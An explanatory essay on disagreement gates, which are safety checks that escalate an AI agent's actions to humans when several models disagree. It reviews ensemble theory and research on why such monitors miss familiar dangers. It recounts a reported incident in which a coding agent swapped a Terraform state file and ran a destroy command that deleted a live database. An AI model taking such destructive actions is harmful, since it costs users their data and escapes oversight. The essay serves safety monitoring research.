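# Does disagreement among models signal danger or only novelty?

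## What is a disagreement gate, and how is danger different from novelty?

A disagreement gate is a safety check for automated systems. It gives several models the same situation, and if their outputs differ by more than a set amount, it either blocks the system's planned action or escalates the decision to a human or a more trusted system before anything happens. Researchers have built such gates for simulated cars and, more recently, for AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to run commands, edit files or spend money. Much of the appeal is that the gate only compares outputs, so nobody has to list the forbidden actions in advance or know the right answer.

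A disagreement gate interrupts people when models that have learned the same task disagree, in the hope that this happens just when something is about to go wrong. But models tend to agree where their training data were plentiful and disagree where the data were thin, so disagreement may track only how unfamiliar a situation is. Many unfamiliar situations are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous, so a gate that tracks unfamiliarity would interrupt people needlessly and miss dangers that look routine.

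### How the gate works

Suppose an agent that maintains a company's servers is about to delete a folder. The gate's software sends the same description (the task, the recent history and the contents of the folder) to five models. Each model returns either an action of its own or a verdict on the proposed one. The software then computes a disagreement score from the five replies. For verdicts, the score can be the share of replies that differ from the majority. For numbers such as steering angles, it can be their spread. If four models return "delete" and one returns "stop", the score is 20%. With a threshold of 30%, the agent deletes the folder. If the threshold is 10%, the software messages a person, and the folder stays until that person answers. Somebody has to choose the threshold, and a lower one takes more of the reviewers' time.

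*Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) describes a disagreement gate used in a system that runs experiments on search ranking. Three models from different developers (GPT-5.2, Gemini Pro 3 and Claude Opus 4.5) receive the same context and vote independently on which idea to try next and whether to keep a code change. The majority wins, but when the models disagree about the direction, a human scientist reads their reasons and decides. This happens on a small fraction of calls. A single model does routine work, such as reading logs. So the designers chose which decisions had the highest stakes before any model voted, and disagreement only determines which of those decisions go to the scientist.

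### Where the several models come from

The best-known way to get several models is the deep ensemble, described in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). An engineer makes several copies of one network design, five by default, and trains them separately on the same training set. Each copy starts from its own random weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and receives the training examples in its own random order. In use, all the copies process the same input, and the software averages their output probabilities.

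Random starting points are enough to produce useful differences between copies trained on the same data, because a neural network can fit the same examples in many ways and copies with different starts settle on different ones. Training pushes the copies towards the same answers only on the training examples, so they can disagree elsewhere. An older technique also gives each copy its own random resample of the data. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this, the results got worse, perhaps because such a resample holds only about 63% of the distinct examples.

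The recipe was meant to produce a better probability, so the average of the copies' probabilities mattered most, but a gate needs their spread. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies the recipe to image classification in astronomy and uses the standard deviation of the copies' probabilities as its disagreement score.

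*Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) points out that the compute and memory needed for a deep ensemble grow in proportion to the number of copies, although five copies already bring a clear gain and more than ten add little. Training five copies of a small image classifier is feasible, but almost no one can train five large language models from scratch just to compare their answers, so people use substitutes.

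One is dropout sampling, which runs a single network many times on the same input, each time with a random subset of its units switched off, and treats the results as if they came from different networks. For language models, the obvious substitute is repeated sampling, because a model picks its words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question. *IRIS* (2026), an agent system for studying structural phase transitions in materials, has each model choose ten times how to handle a problem case. In its test of the gate, a fix goes ahead only if at least *k* of the ten repeats choose it, and otherwise the case goes to a human. The test varies *k* from 1 to 10 over 53 cases and counts harmful fixes separately from cases passed to the human, which few designs do.

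The models can also come from different developers, as in the search-ranking system. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses a variant that needs less compute because the second model doesn't have to write an answer. Instead, the second model processes the first model's answer in a single pass, and the score is how improbable that answer's words are under the second model.

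These substitutes measure slightly different things. Ten repeats of one model share every weight, so a flaw in the weights can turn up in all ten. Models from different developers have less in common, but they still share training data and defaults, so *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a method for testing models on a particular application, treats their agreement as weak evidence that an answer is correct. It gives disagreement more weight, citing a project that used models to translate software. A second model, tried only to save money, differed from the first on one unit of code, and the difference exposed a wrong translation that had already passed as correct. But many tasks have more than one good answer, so two models can differ and both be right, and some disagreement is therefore a sign of neither novelty nor trouble.

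### Novelty, error and danger

Novelty is how much a situation differs from the training data. Error is a difference between the model's output and the correct output, whatever its consequences. Danger is the probability that an action, if carried out, causes serious harm, weighted by how bad the harm is. People easily infer that the model is probably wrong because the situation is new, and that something bad will probably happen because the model is wrong, but each inference holds only some of the time.

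Work on disagreement gates can also blur the difference between novelty and danger. In *DADAgger*, Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash (2023) trained a simulated racing car to imitate an expert driver. After each drive, their program ranked the moments by how much the steering predictions varied under dropout, and asked the expert for the right action only at the top-ranked moments. When it asked about 20% of the moments, every training run learned to complete a lap, compared with 40% of runs that asked about moments picked at random. Disagreement was therefore useful for choosing what to ask the expert. Haridas and colleagues describe the high-variance moments as outside the training distribution, or novel, but they did not measure whether the car was in more danger there.

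There is direct evidence on the first step, from novelty to error. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect novelty detector, which they could do because they knew which test images came from the familiar collection. They paired each of three familiar image collections with nine unfamiliar ones, ran two network designs on every pair, and checked how many of the networks' errors the detector would catch. When the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object the network had no label for, the detector still missed more than 7% of the errors in most tests, because the network made those errors on familiar images. It missed a larger share, and also rejected many correct answers, when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or tampered with.

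One network in the same study classified 94% of ordinary test images correctly, and 80% after the researchers doubled the brightness, so most of the altered images were novel but caused no error. The network also misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, the most familiar inputs it could receive, so an input doesn't have to be novel to cause an error.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, turn this separation into a classification of safety monitors. Novelty monitors should examine only the input. Monitors that examine the model's internal states or output, including ensembles and dropout, are error monitors, and they are judged by whether the predictions were correct. The framework also has a third boundary, the operating conditions that the designers permit, and training data can fall outside it.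 For an experiment on landing aircraft by camera, the researchers found that only about 64% of the training images in an existing runway collection fell inside the permitted approach path, and they removed the rest before training their network. If they had kept those images, some situations that the designers had ruled out would not have been novel to the network.

The second step, from error to danger, gets less attention. In that landing experiment, an image counts as an error if the system misses the runway or draws its box too loosely. Whether a loose box endangers anybody depends on how high the aircraft is and on what the pilot or autopilot does with the position. An agent can also cause harm without making a mistake, by correctly carrying out a harmful request. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which tests when language models hand decisions to humans, assigns the same penalty to every wrong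 decision within a setting and has the agent escalate when its estimated chance of being right falls below a threshold. That rule is sensible where mistakes are about equally serious. But an agent with access to a live database can make mistakes that are harmless or that end a business, and its chance of being right doesn't distinguish between them.

### Four kinds of case

Sorting cases by whether they are novel or familiar and whether they are safe or harmful gives four categories. Car engineers already use a similar grid. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the safety standard ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and aims to shrink the set that is both unknown and hazardous. "Known" there means known to the car's developers, not familiar to the model, but both grids separate unfamiliarity from harm.

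| | Safe | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel** | An agent reads the opening hours off a web page with a bizarre layout | An agent types an amount in cents into a strange payment system that expects euros, and a supplier gets a hundred times the fee |
| **Familiar** | An agent runs a project's tests, as in thousands of earlier sessions | An agent uses a routine delete command on the live database instead of the temporary copies |

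Actions that are both familiar and harmful are difficult for a disagreement gate, and a real incident included one. On 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was moving a website with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He published the timeline as alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and Nolan (2026) reported it for *Fortune* in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*. The agent was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a record of what exists. Grigorev had left that record on his old computer, so Terraform began to create everything again. The long list of new resources alarmed him, and he stopped it. That step was unusual, but it left only some duplicate resources.

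Grigorev then told the agent to remove the duplicates, and fetched the old record from the other computer. He did not notice that the agent unpacked it and replaced the current record with it. Next, the agent proposed running "terraform destroy", the standard command for removing what Terraform has made. "That looked logical", he wrote, and he let it run. But the old record described his live course platform, so the command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he could not see and restored it about 24 hours later.

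Nobody ran a disagreement gate that night, so we can only guess that five models would have agreed on the command. Still, a second reviewer, a professional who knew the system, objected to the harmless step and approved the ruinous one. The guess also assumes that the models would have received only the command and the task, which would have given them little to disagree about. If they had also received the contents of the swapped record, one of them might have objected.

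### How to score a gate

A gate can fail by escalating a safe action (a false alarm) or by not escalating a harmful one (a miss). Recall is the share of harmful actions that the gate escalates, so misses lower it. Precision is the share of escalated actions that are harmful, so false alarms lower it. Recall and precision depend on the threshold, but AUROC does not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking.

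Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions. Of these, 1,000 are novel, and 200 of those are harmful. The other 9,000 are familiar, and 90 of those are harmful. Suppose also that the gate responds only to novelty, so it escalates every novel action and no others.

| | Harmful | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Novel (escalated)** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| **Familiar (allowed to run)** | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |
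| **Total** | 290 | 9,710 | 10,000 |

Recall is 200 out of 290, or 69%, and precision is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. The AUROC compares every harmful action with every safe one. In 63% of these pairs, the harmful action is novel and the safe one is familiar, so the harmful one scores higher. In about 3%, the reverse is true. The remaining 34% are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is about 0.63 + 0.17 = 0.80.

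The overall AUROC of 0.80, which would look respectable in a results table, comes entirely from the difference in harm rates between novel actions (20% harmful) and familiar ones (1%). Novel actions all get the same score, harmful or not, so the AUROC among them is 0.5. It is also 0.5 among familiar actions, so the gate's scores don't separate harmful actions from safe ones within either group.

Such a gate has some value. A reviewer who checks its escalations finds harm in one case out of five, compared with about one in 34 for actions picked at random. But this advantage depends on the mix of cases. If the agent moves to a job where only 10 of the 1,000 novel actions are harmful, and the familiar actions stay the same, the gate has a recall of 10%, a precision of 1% and an AUROC of 0.5. A careless test can also overstate the gate's performance. If researchers take all their harmful cases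 from novel situations and all their safe cases from familiar ones, the gate has an AUROC of 1.

The count also treats every harmful action alike, though some are more dangerous than others. The 90 misses could include the deleted database while the 200 catches are mostly small overpayments. Similarly, *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that the size of an area in ISO 21448's grid represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk they pose.

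A real detector had a problem similar to the one in the invented example, though it read one model's internal states instead of comparing several models. In *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted*, the security company Zenity forced a language model to begin a harmful answer to a medical, legal or security question, and trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model would carry on or correct itself. The classifier's AUROC was 0.80. But the topic of the question could also be predicted from the same internal states, with an AUROC of 0.999, and when the researchers trained the classifier on one topic and tested it on another, it was useless in five of the six combinations. Zenity concluded that the classifier had relied on the topic. The failure on new topics is better evidence for this than the near-perfect topic score, because a classifier may not use all the information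 available to it. Scoring the classifier separately within each topic would have tested the conclusion directly.

A fair test of a disagreement gate therefore needs cases in all four cells and separate scores for the novel and familiar cases. Only a score above chance within a group shows that disagreement carries information about harm beyond what novelty supplies. The researchers also have to decide which cases are novel without looking at the disagreement, or the test is circular. For a similar reason, Dario and colleagues want novelty monitors to examine only the input, because a signal drawn from the model's output mixes how strange the input is with how the model handles it. Judging novelty this way is hard for language models, since developers seldom publish the training data. Familiar, harmful cases are also slow to collect. At the rates in the example, someone has to check 9,000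 routine actions to find 90 harmful ones. Evidence from robots, vehicles and agents counts as evidence about danger only if it meets this standard.

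## What does disagreement among models measure?

A short algebraic derivation in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1994) shows how much disagreement among models can reveal about error.

### The error that members share

Suppose that several models predict the same number. Write *y* for the true value, *f* for one model's prediction and *m* for the mean of all the predictions. The model's error, *f* − *y*, is the distance from its prediction to the mean, *f* − *m*, plus the distance from the mean to the truth, *m* − *y*. Squaring that sum gives (*f* − *m*)² + (*m* − *y*)² + 2(*f* − *m*)(*m* − *y*). Averaging over all the models removes the last term, because predictions above the mean cancel those below it. The rest is the ambiguity decomposition:

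average squared error of the members = squared error of their mean + variance of the members

Krogh and Vedelsby use "ambiguity" for the variance of the members' outputs on a given input, which measures how much the ensemble disagrees. This variance is calculated from the outputs alone. Comparing outputs cannot reveal the error that the members have in common, which is the squared error of their mean, because calculating that error requires the true value.

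Suppose five models in a car estimate how many metres it needs to stop, and the true value is 10. Here are two sets of predictions they might make:

| Predictions | Mean | Variance | Squared error of the mean | Average squared error of the members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 64 | 64.4 |
| 4, 16, 10, 7, 13 | 10 | 18 | 0 | 18 |

In the first set, the models nearly agree and are all badly wrong. A car that relied on their mean would start braking two metres from an obstacle when it needed ten. In the second set, the predictions are scattered, but their mean is exactly right. A gate that escalates when the variance exceeds 5 would escalate only the second set.

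Even the full squared error would not measure danger here. Predictions of 18, 18, 17, 18 and 19 have the same variance and squared error as the first set, but they would only make the car stop eight metres early.

Because the squared error of the mean is never negative, the decomposition implies that the members' average squared error is at least as large as their variance. Wide disagreement therefore proves that some members are far from the truth, but close agreement does not show that the members are accurate. Disagreement can also fail to detect novelty, because members with a strong common bias agree even on inputs outside the training data, as Krogh and Vedelsby note.

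In practice, disagreement and error often rise together. When Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks to reproduce a square wave, the two were strongly, though not perfectly, correlated across inputs. They then built a training set by repeatedly drawing 800 random inputs and adding the one on which the networks disagreed most. Over 40 repetitions of the experiment, this gave clearly smaller errors than adding random examples. Haridas and colleagues used disagreement in the same way with their racing car. Choosing training data this way tolerates an imperfect signal, because an unhelpful question does little harm.

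The same algebra implies that if the members' average error stays the same, more disagreement makes their mean more accurate, which is in tension with the idea of a disagreement gate. Krogh and Vedelsby wrote, "We want the networks to disagree!" *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies the decomposition to yes-or-no forecasts by AI models, where the squared error of the averaged forecast equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. So the scatter may cancel out if a system acts on the mean, but it is part of the error if the system acts on one member's output.

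Majority votes don't have this guarantee. *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (2018) notes that an ensemble that classifies can make more errors than its average member. Suppose three models answer three yes-or-no questions, and each model gets a different one right. Each model is wrong on two questions, but the majority is wrong on all three.

### Votes, probabilities and chance

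When models choose among labels or actions, the simplest measure is vote disagreement. This can be either the share of votes that differ from the majority or the share of pairs of models that disagree. The four-to-one vote on deleting a folder scores 20% by the first measure and 40% by the second, because the dissenter casts one of the five votes but is in four of the ten pairs. A threshold chosen for one measure therefore doesn't apply to the other.

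Votes also discard how sure each model was. A second measure keeps the probabilities and uses entropy, which is minus the sum of *p* log₂ *p* over the possible answers. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is 1 bit when the forecast is 50% and 0 when it is certain. The disagreement score is the entropy of the members' mean forecast minus the mean of their own entropies. It is high when the members are individually sure and contradict one another, and zero when they all give the same forecast, however undecided that forecast is. Suppose four models estimate the probability that a server will restart cleanly:

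| Estimates | Votes (yes–no) | Entropy of the mean | Mean entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, 99%, 1%, 1% | 2–2 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 51%, 52%, 49%, 48% | 2–2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 4–0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

The subtraction separates two sources of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the outcome, as with a coin toss, and remains however much data the models have. When the estimates are 99% and 1%, at least two of the models are badly wrong about the server, and more data could correct them. When the estimates are near 50%, the models agree that the restart is close to a coin toss, and tiny differences split their votes. The votes look the same in both cases, but the entropy difference is large in the first and close to zero in the second.

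The hardest case for a safety gate is the one where all four models estimate a 90% chance of success. If they are right, one restart in ten fails, which is dangerous if a failed restart destroys a database. But both measures of disagreement are zero, since models that have learned a risk well will agree about it.

The separation also works less cleanly in real networks. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained a deep ensemble on an artificial curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, with almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. On part of the left side, the networks all missed the true shape in a similar way. Their estimate of noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, included these errors and was therefore too high. Their disagreement stayed low because they shared the same error, as with the predictions 2, 2, 3, 2 and 1.

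The members of a deep ensemble also share one training set, so their spread cannot reflect how the predictions would have changed with a different sample of data. Jiménez and colleagues estimated the full spread by drawing 20 fresh datasets and training ten networks on each. It was larger than the spread of an ordinary ensemble or of ensembles whose members each received a random resample of the same data. The researchers advise treating ensemble estimates as a lower bound on the uncertainty that better knowledge could remove.

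### When disagreement equals error

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found conditions under which two models disagree about as often as each one is wrong. They trained pairs of image classifiers on the same data from different random starting points, and counted how often the two gave different labels to new images. If each network mislabels 34% of the images, the two could disagree on anywhere from none of them (if they make identical mistakes) to 68% (if they are never wrong about the same image). In one test, the average error was 33.7% and the average disagreement was 30.7%. The two rates were similarly close across three image collections and many network settings.

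Jiang and colleagues explain this with a theorem. If the ensemble is calibrated on the test data, the expected disagreement between two of its networks equals the expected error of one. The ensemble's confidence in an answer is the share of networks that give that answer, so calibration means answers with 80% of the votes are right 80% of the time.

To see why the theorem holds, take all the images that 80% of the networks label "cat" and 20% label "dog". The chance that two randomly chosen networks disagree about one of these images is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of the images show cats, and 20% of the networks are wrong about each of them. The other 20% show dogs, and 80% of the networks are wrong about each of those. The average error is therefore also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. The same calculation works for any other split of the votes, and so for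 the whole test set, because calibration makes the true label behave like the vote of one more randomly chosen network.

*It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) connects the theorem to the split between bias and variance. For votes, the expected disagreement is the variance, and the expected error rate is half the average squared error. Under calibration, the two terms of the ambiguity decomposition are therefore equal on average, so the observable spread among the networks is as large as their unobservable shared error. If the shared error is larger than the spread, disagreement understates the error rate.

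Disagreement equals the error rate on average over groups of images, but not for each image. In the example, disagreement is 32% on every image, while either 20% or 80% of the networks are wrong about a given image. That is tolerable for a gate, which only needs to be right on average about cases with the same score. The calibration condition is harder to accept. If every network that training could produce gives the same answer, calibration requires that answer to be right, so the theorem excludes by assumption the case where all the networks agree and are wrong.

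Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, replied that calibration gets worse when models disagree more, which is when a gate most depends on it. They trained 25 classifiers on the image collection CIFAR-10 and tested them on its test images and on CINIC-10, which adds images of the same ten kinds of object from another source. In both tests, calibration got worse as they included images with more disagreement, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. They also called the method circular, because checking calibration on new data requires the correct labels, and with those labels one can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper.

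The measurements supported disagreement as a predictor of error more than they supported the theorem, since error still rose almost in a straight line as disagreement increased. But Kirsch and Gal point out that vote disagreement reflects total uncertainty, including aleatoric uncertainty. The theorem applies equally to two random answers from a single calibrated model, which can differ whenever the model's probabilities are spread over several answers. Ten samples from one language model can therefore disagree even when further training would not improve its probabilities.

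Assuming that groups of language models are calibrated would be risky. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) combined the answers of several models into one probability, weighting each model by its estimated reliability. The average confidence was 99.1%, but only 76.9% of the answers were right. This result doesn't test the theorem directly, because that confidence is not a plain share of votes. However, the models did share wrong answers more often than independent models would.

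Calibration is not strictly necessary either. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether agreement among models can be used to rank them by accuracy on shifted data. On cell images from new laboratory batches, the ranking was nearly perfect (rank correlation 0.98), although calibration had broken down. On tissue images from a different hospital, the correlation was −0.64, so the models ranked higher tended to be less accurate. Without labels, a user would have trouble telling which case applied.

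Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, offer a partial fix that does not assume calibration. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with a classifier on the old data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. Suppose the classifier's error on the old data is 5%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of the old data and 30% of the new. The upper limit on the classifier's error on the new data is then 5% + (30% − 2%) = 33%, plus a margin for the sample size. This limit is valid if the classifier's error increases from the old data to the new by no more than its disagreement with the critic does.

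For ordinary training methods, two versions of this limit held in 99% and 100% of the tests. Four earlier methods, which aimed at accurate estimates instead of safe limits, avoided understating the error in only 12% to 30% of the tests. But the two limits were less precise, off by 15 and 28 percentage points on average, compared with 7 to 11 for the earlier methods. The limit can also fail if somebody tampers with the data. In one such test in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025), the real error was 36% and Rosenfeld and Garg's limit was 20%. A better way of training the critic raised the limit to 29%, which was still too low. The method also gives only one number for a whole dataset, so an operator could use it to decide not to trust an agent in a new job, but not to identify which action to stop.

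### Disagreement about actions and disagreement about harm

The ambiguity decomposition and the theorem both assume that each input has one correct output, but there are often several good actions. Suppose there is a box on the road with room to pass on either side. Three driving models steer 20 degrees to the left and two steer 20 degrees to the right. Vote disagreement is 40%, yet both routes are safe, so if the car follows any one model, an escalation is a false alarm. Averaging the outputs would create a danger, because the car would steer 4 degrees to the left and might hit the box. If instead a cyclist is coming up on the left and all five models steer left, the car hits the cyclist even though disagreement is zero.

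A gate's designer can ask the models a different question. The software fixes on one proposed action, and each model estimates the probability that it would cause serious harm. This question has one correct answer even where several actions are good. Here is how the two polls might compare when the proposed action is to steer left:

| Situation | Actions chosen | Estimated probability of serious harm |
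|---|---|---|
| Both routes are safe | 3 left, 2 right | 1%, 1%, 2%, 1%, 1% |
| Left is dangerous, and every model detects it | 5 left | 30%, 35%, 30%, 25%, 30% |
| Left is dangerous, and one model detects it | 5 left | 1%, 2%, 60%, 1%, 1% |
| Left is dangerous, and no model detects it | 5 left | 1%, 1%, 2%, 1%, 1% |

A model can choose an action and still rate it as risky, for instance if its training rewarded speed. A gate that compares the chosen actions escalates only the case where both routes are safe. Comparing the harm estimates works better, but it can still miss a danger that every model detects, because models that all put the risk at about 30% hardly disagree. The gate has to use the level of the estimates as well as their spread. If it escalates whenever the mean estimate is above 5%, it catches both the danger that every model detects (a mean of 30%) and the danger that only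 one model detects (a mean of 13%). Neither the chosen actions nor the harm estimates help when no model detects the danger.

Many gates have each model decide whether the proposed action should go ahead. That decision depends on both the model's estimate of the harm and its tolerance for risk. Two models that both put the risk at 10% will disagree if one approves risks up to 5% and the other up to 20%. Two models that put it at 1% and 9% will both approve if each has a limit of 10%, although one estimate is nine times the other.

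Having models estimate the probability of serious harm gives up some of the simplicity that makes disagreement gates appealing. Somebody has to define serious harm, and the models have to predict consequences. A driving model trained to imitate careful drivers has plenty of steering in its training data but perhaps no crashes, so its estimates of harm may be guesses. The probability of harm also doesn't measure its severity, so the models would have to estimate that too.

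The models also need the facts that the harm depends on. In Grigorev's case, those facts were in the swapped record, so asking what "terraform destroy" would delete would have helped only if it led a person or program to open that record.

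## Can disagreement tell a harmful change of data from a harmless one?

A distribution shift can make a model less accurate or leave its accuracy unchanged. If a hospital replaces its slide scanner, for example, every image may have a new tint, and the hospital's tumour classifier may or may not make more mistakes as a result. A good alarm would go off only if mistakes increase, but ordinary disagreement among models doesn't even reliably show that the data have changed.

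### Are ensembles less certain about unfamiliar data?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who described the deep ensemble, trained networks to read handwritten digits and then gave them images of letters. Every available label was wrong for a letter, so a sensible prediction would spread its probability over the ten digits. As the researchers added networks, the entropy of the averaged prediction on letters rose much faster than it did with dropout sampling, which still gave almost certain predictions for some letters. Adding networks also lowered the error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 22.2% for one network to 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten.

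But the entropy of the networks' average prediction also rises when each network is undecided, even if they all agree, so the letter test didn't measure disagreement alone. The researchers examined disagreement separately only by looking at examples. The networks disagreed more about letters that looked unlike any digit, and agreed most about the letter "I", which looks like a 1. Networks can therefore agree closely about an unfamiliar input if it resembles a familiar one.

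Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran a large comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data. They found that rescaling a network's probabilities after training, a common remedy for overconfidence, fell short under shift, while some methods that combine several models did surprisingly well. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, summarize the comparison differently: deep ensembles were generally best, but every method's estimates got worse as the shift increased. Outperforming the other methods is therefore only weak support for using ensembles as a safety gate, because a gate matters most when the shift is large.

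### Where the extra disagreement comes from

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether disagreement among an ensemble's networks gives any information about novelty that the networks' average uncertainty does not. They separated that average uncertainty from the variance among the networks' predictions, which measures disagreement. If disagreement adds information, the networks should disagree more on shifted images than on familiar ones even when their average uncertainty is the same for both.

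Abe and colleagues trained 13 ensembles of five networks each, ten on the small-image collection CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. They tested the ensembles on familiar images and on shifted ones, which came from a new round of collection or a different source, or had added blur or fog. The networks disagreed more on the shifted images. But when the researchers compared images on which the networks had the same average uncertainty, the difference in every test was either only a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

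Here is how that can happen, with invented numbers:

| | Easy images (variance 0.01) | Hard images (variance 0.10) | Average variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | 90% | 10% | 0.019 |
| **Shifted** | 70% | 30% | 0.037 |

The average variance is about twice as high on the shifted images, but only because more of them are hard. Familiar and shifted images that are equally hard get the same variance. This partly helps a gate, because difficulty is more closely related to error than novelty is. It also means a single network's own uncertainty may provide much of the same information with a fifth of the computation.

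Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble of four small networks with one larger network. Both had the same average squared error in their probabilities, 0.084 on familiar images and 0.210 on newly collected ones. They also improved on a single small network for mostly the same images, with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on new ones. The variance of an ensemble equals the improvement from averaging, so the small networks disagreed largely on images where a larger network would have done better. Their disagreement therefore partly reflects how small they are.

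The study doesn't contradict the experiment with letters, because all its shifted images showed kinds of object for which the networks had labels. It also covers only neural networks large enough to fit their training data closely, and Abe and colleagues warn that other ensembles, such as random forests, may behave differently. When they tested exact Bayesian inference, which weighs every possible model by how well it fits the data, disagreement did stay higher on unfamiliar inputs after they allowed for noise. The fault may therefore lie more in deep ensembles, which only approximate exact inference, than in disagreement itself.

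### Unfamiliar inputs that get confident answers

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue more broadly that two kinds of novelty detector fail to measure whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Many detectors use a classifier's uncertainty, which depends on how hard it is to choose among the classifier's labels. Others use the distance between the input's features (the network's internal description of the input) and those of the training images.

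In one example, a classifier trained on planes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. It had only learned what separates cats from planes and trucks, and dogs share much of what sets cats apart, so its features for dogs and cats overlapped. A detector based on those features separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Five copies of such a classifier could easily agree that a dog is a cat, because their training doesn't reward telling the two apart.

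Familiar images can also cause uncertainty. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is right and a classifier is uncertain, even though the photographs come from the same collection as its training data. Li and colleagues tried to use uncertainty scores to separate these photographs from images of new kinds of object, but the scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Li and colleagues extend the argument to ensembles. If disagreement represents epistemic uncertainty, it should shrink as the training set grows. With unlimited pictures of planes, cats and trucks, the members would all agree, but a picture of a dog would still be novel. Li and colleagues fitted a final layer on top of an already trained network, using more and more data. As the data grew, the resulting model became worse at detecting novelty, and its performance approached that of a single model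 with no estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

That experiment suits the argument because a single layer has one best solution, and more data leads to it. Whole networks can fit the same data in many ways, and might keep disagreeing about dogs no matter how many cats they have been trained on. The letter experiment suggests that they sometimes do. Still, the argument shows that disagreement about labels can fail to track novelty, even in a perfectly trained ensemble.

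Poor novelty detection isn't always a defect in a safety gate. Engineers usually want a model to handle typed digits as well as handwritten ones, and copies of such a model will agree on both. Making a model more hesitant can also make it less accurate. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images, its accuracy fell by more than 10% on images that had changed in appearance but still showed familiar objects. It makes more sense for a gate to look for changes that cause errors than for every change.

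### Training classifiers to disagree

Ginsberg and colleagues designed a test called Detectron to tell harmful changes of data from harmless ones. Like Rosenfeld and Garg's critic method, it trains new models to disagree with the deployed one, but it produces an alarm instead of an upper limit on the error.

Suppose a hospital has a tumour classifier and ten unlabelled slides from a second hospital. Detectron trains another classifier of the same design on the original training data, but also rewards it for labelling the ten new slides differently from the hospital's classifier. Each disagreement counts 1/11 as much as a correct training label, so disagreeing on all ten slides counts less than getting one more training example right. Training also stops if accuracy on held-out slides from the original data drops by more than 5%. The new classifier can therefore disagree only where the original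 data don't determine the answer.

Detectron then sets aside the slides on which the new classifier disagreed and trains another to disagree on the rest. It trains up to five classifiers this way. The disagreement rate is the share of the ten slides on which at least one of them disagreed with the deployed classifier.

That rate means little by itself, because a flexible classifier can learn to disagree about some familiar slides too. So Detectron repeats the whole procedure 100 times with random sets of ten unused slides from the first hospital. Detectron raises an alarm if the second hospital's rate is higher than 95% of these rates. By design, an unchanged batch should cause an alarm about 5% of the time.

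Ginsberg and colleagues tested the method on tissue slides from different hospitals, heart-disease records from different countries' health systems, and a newly collected version of CIFAR-10. They drew 100 random batches for each batch size and counted how often each method detected the shift:

| Data | Batch size | Ensemble disagreement | Ensemble entropy | Detectron's disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
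| Tissue slides | 10 | 10% | 14% | 97% |
| Tissue slides | 50 | 13% | 82% | 96% |
| Heart records | 10 | 2% | 13% | 24% |
| Heart records | 50 | 32% | 64% | 82% |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 10 | 23% | 33% | 37% |
| New CIFAR-10 images | 50 | 74% | 68% | 83% |

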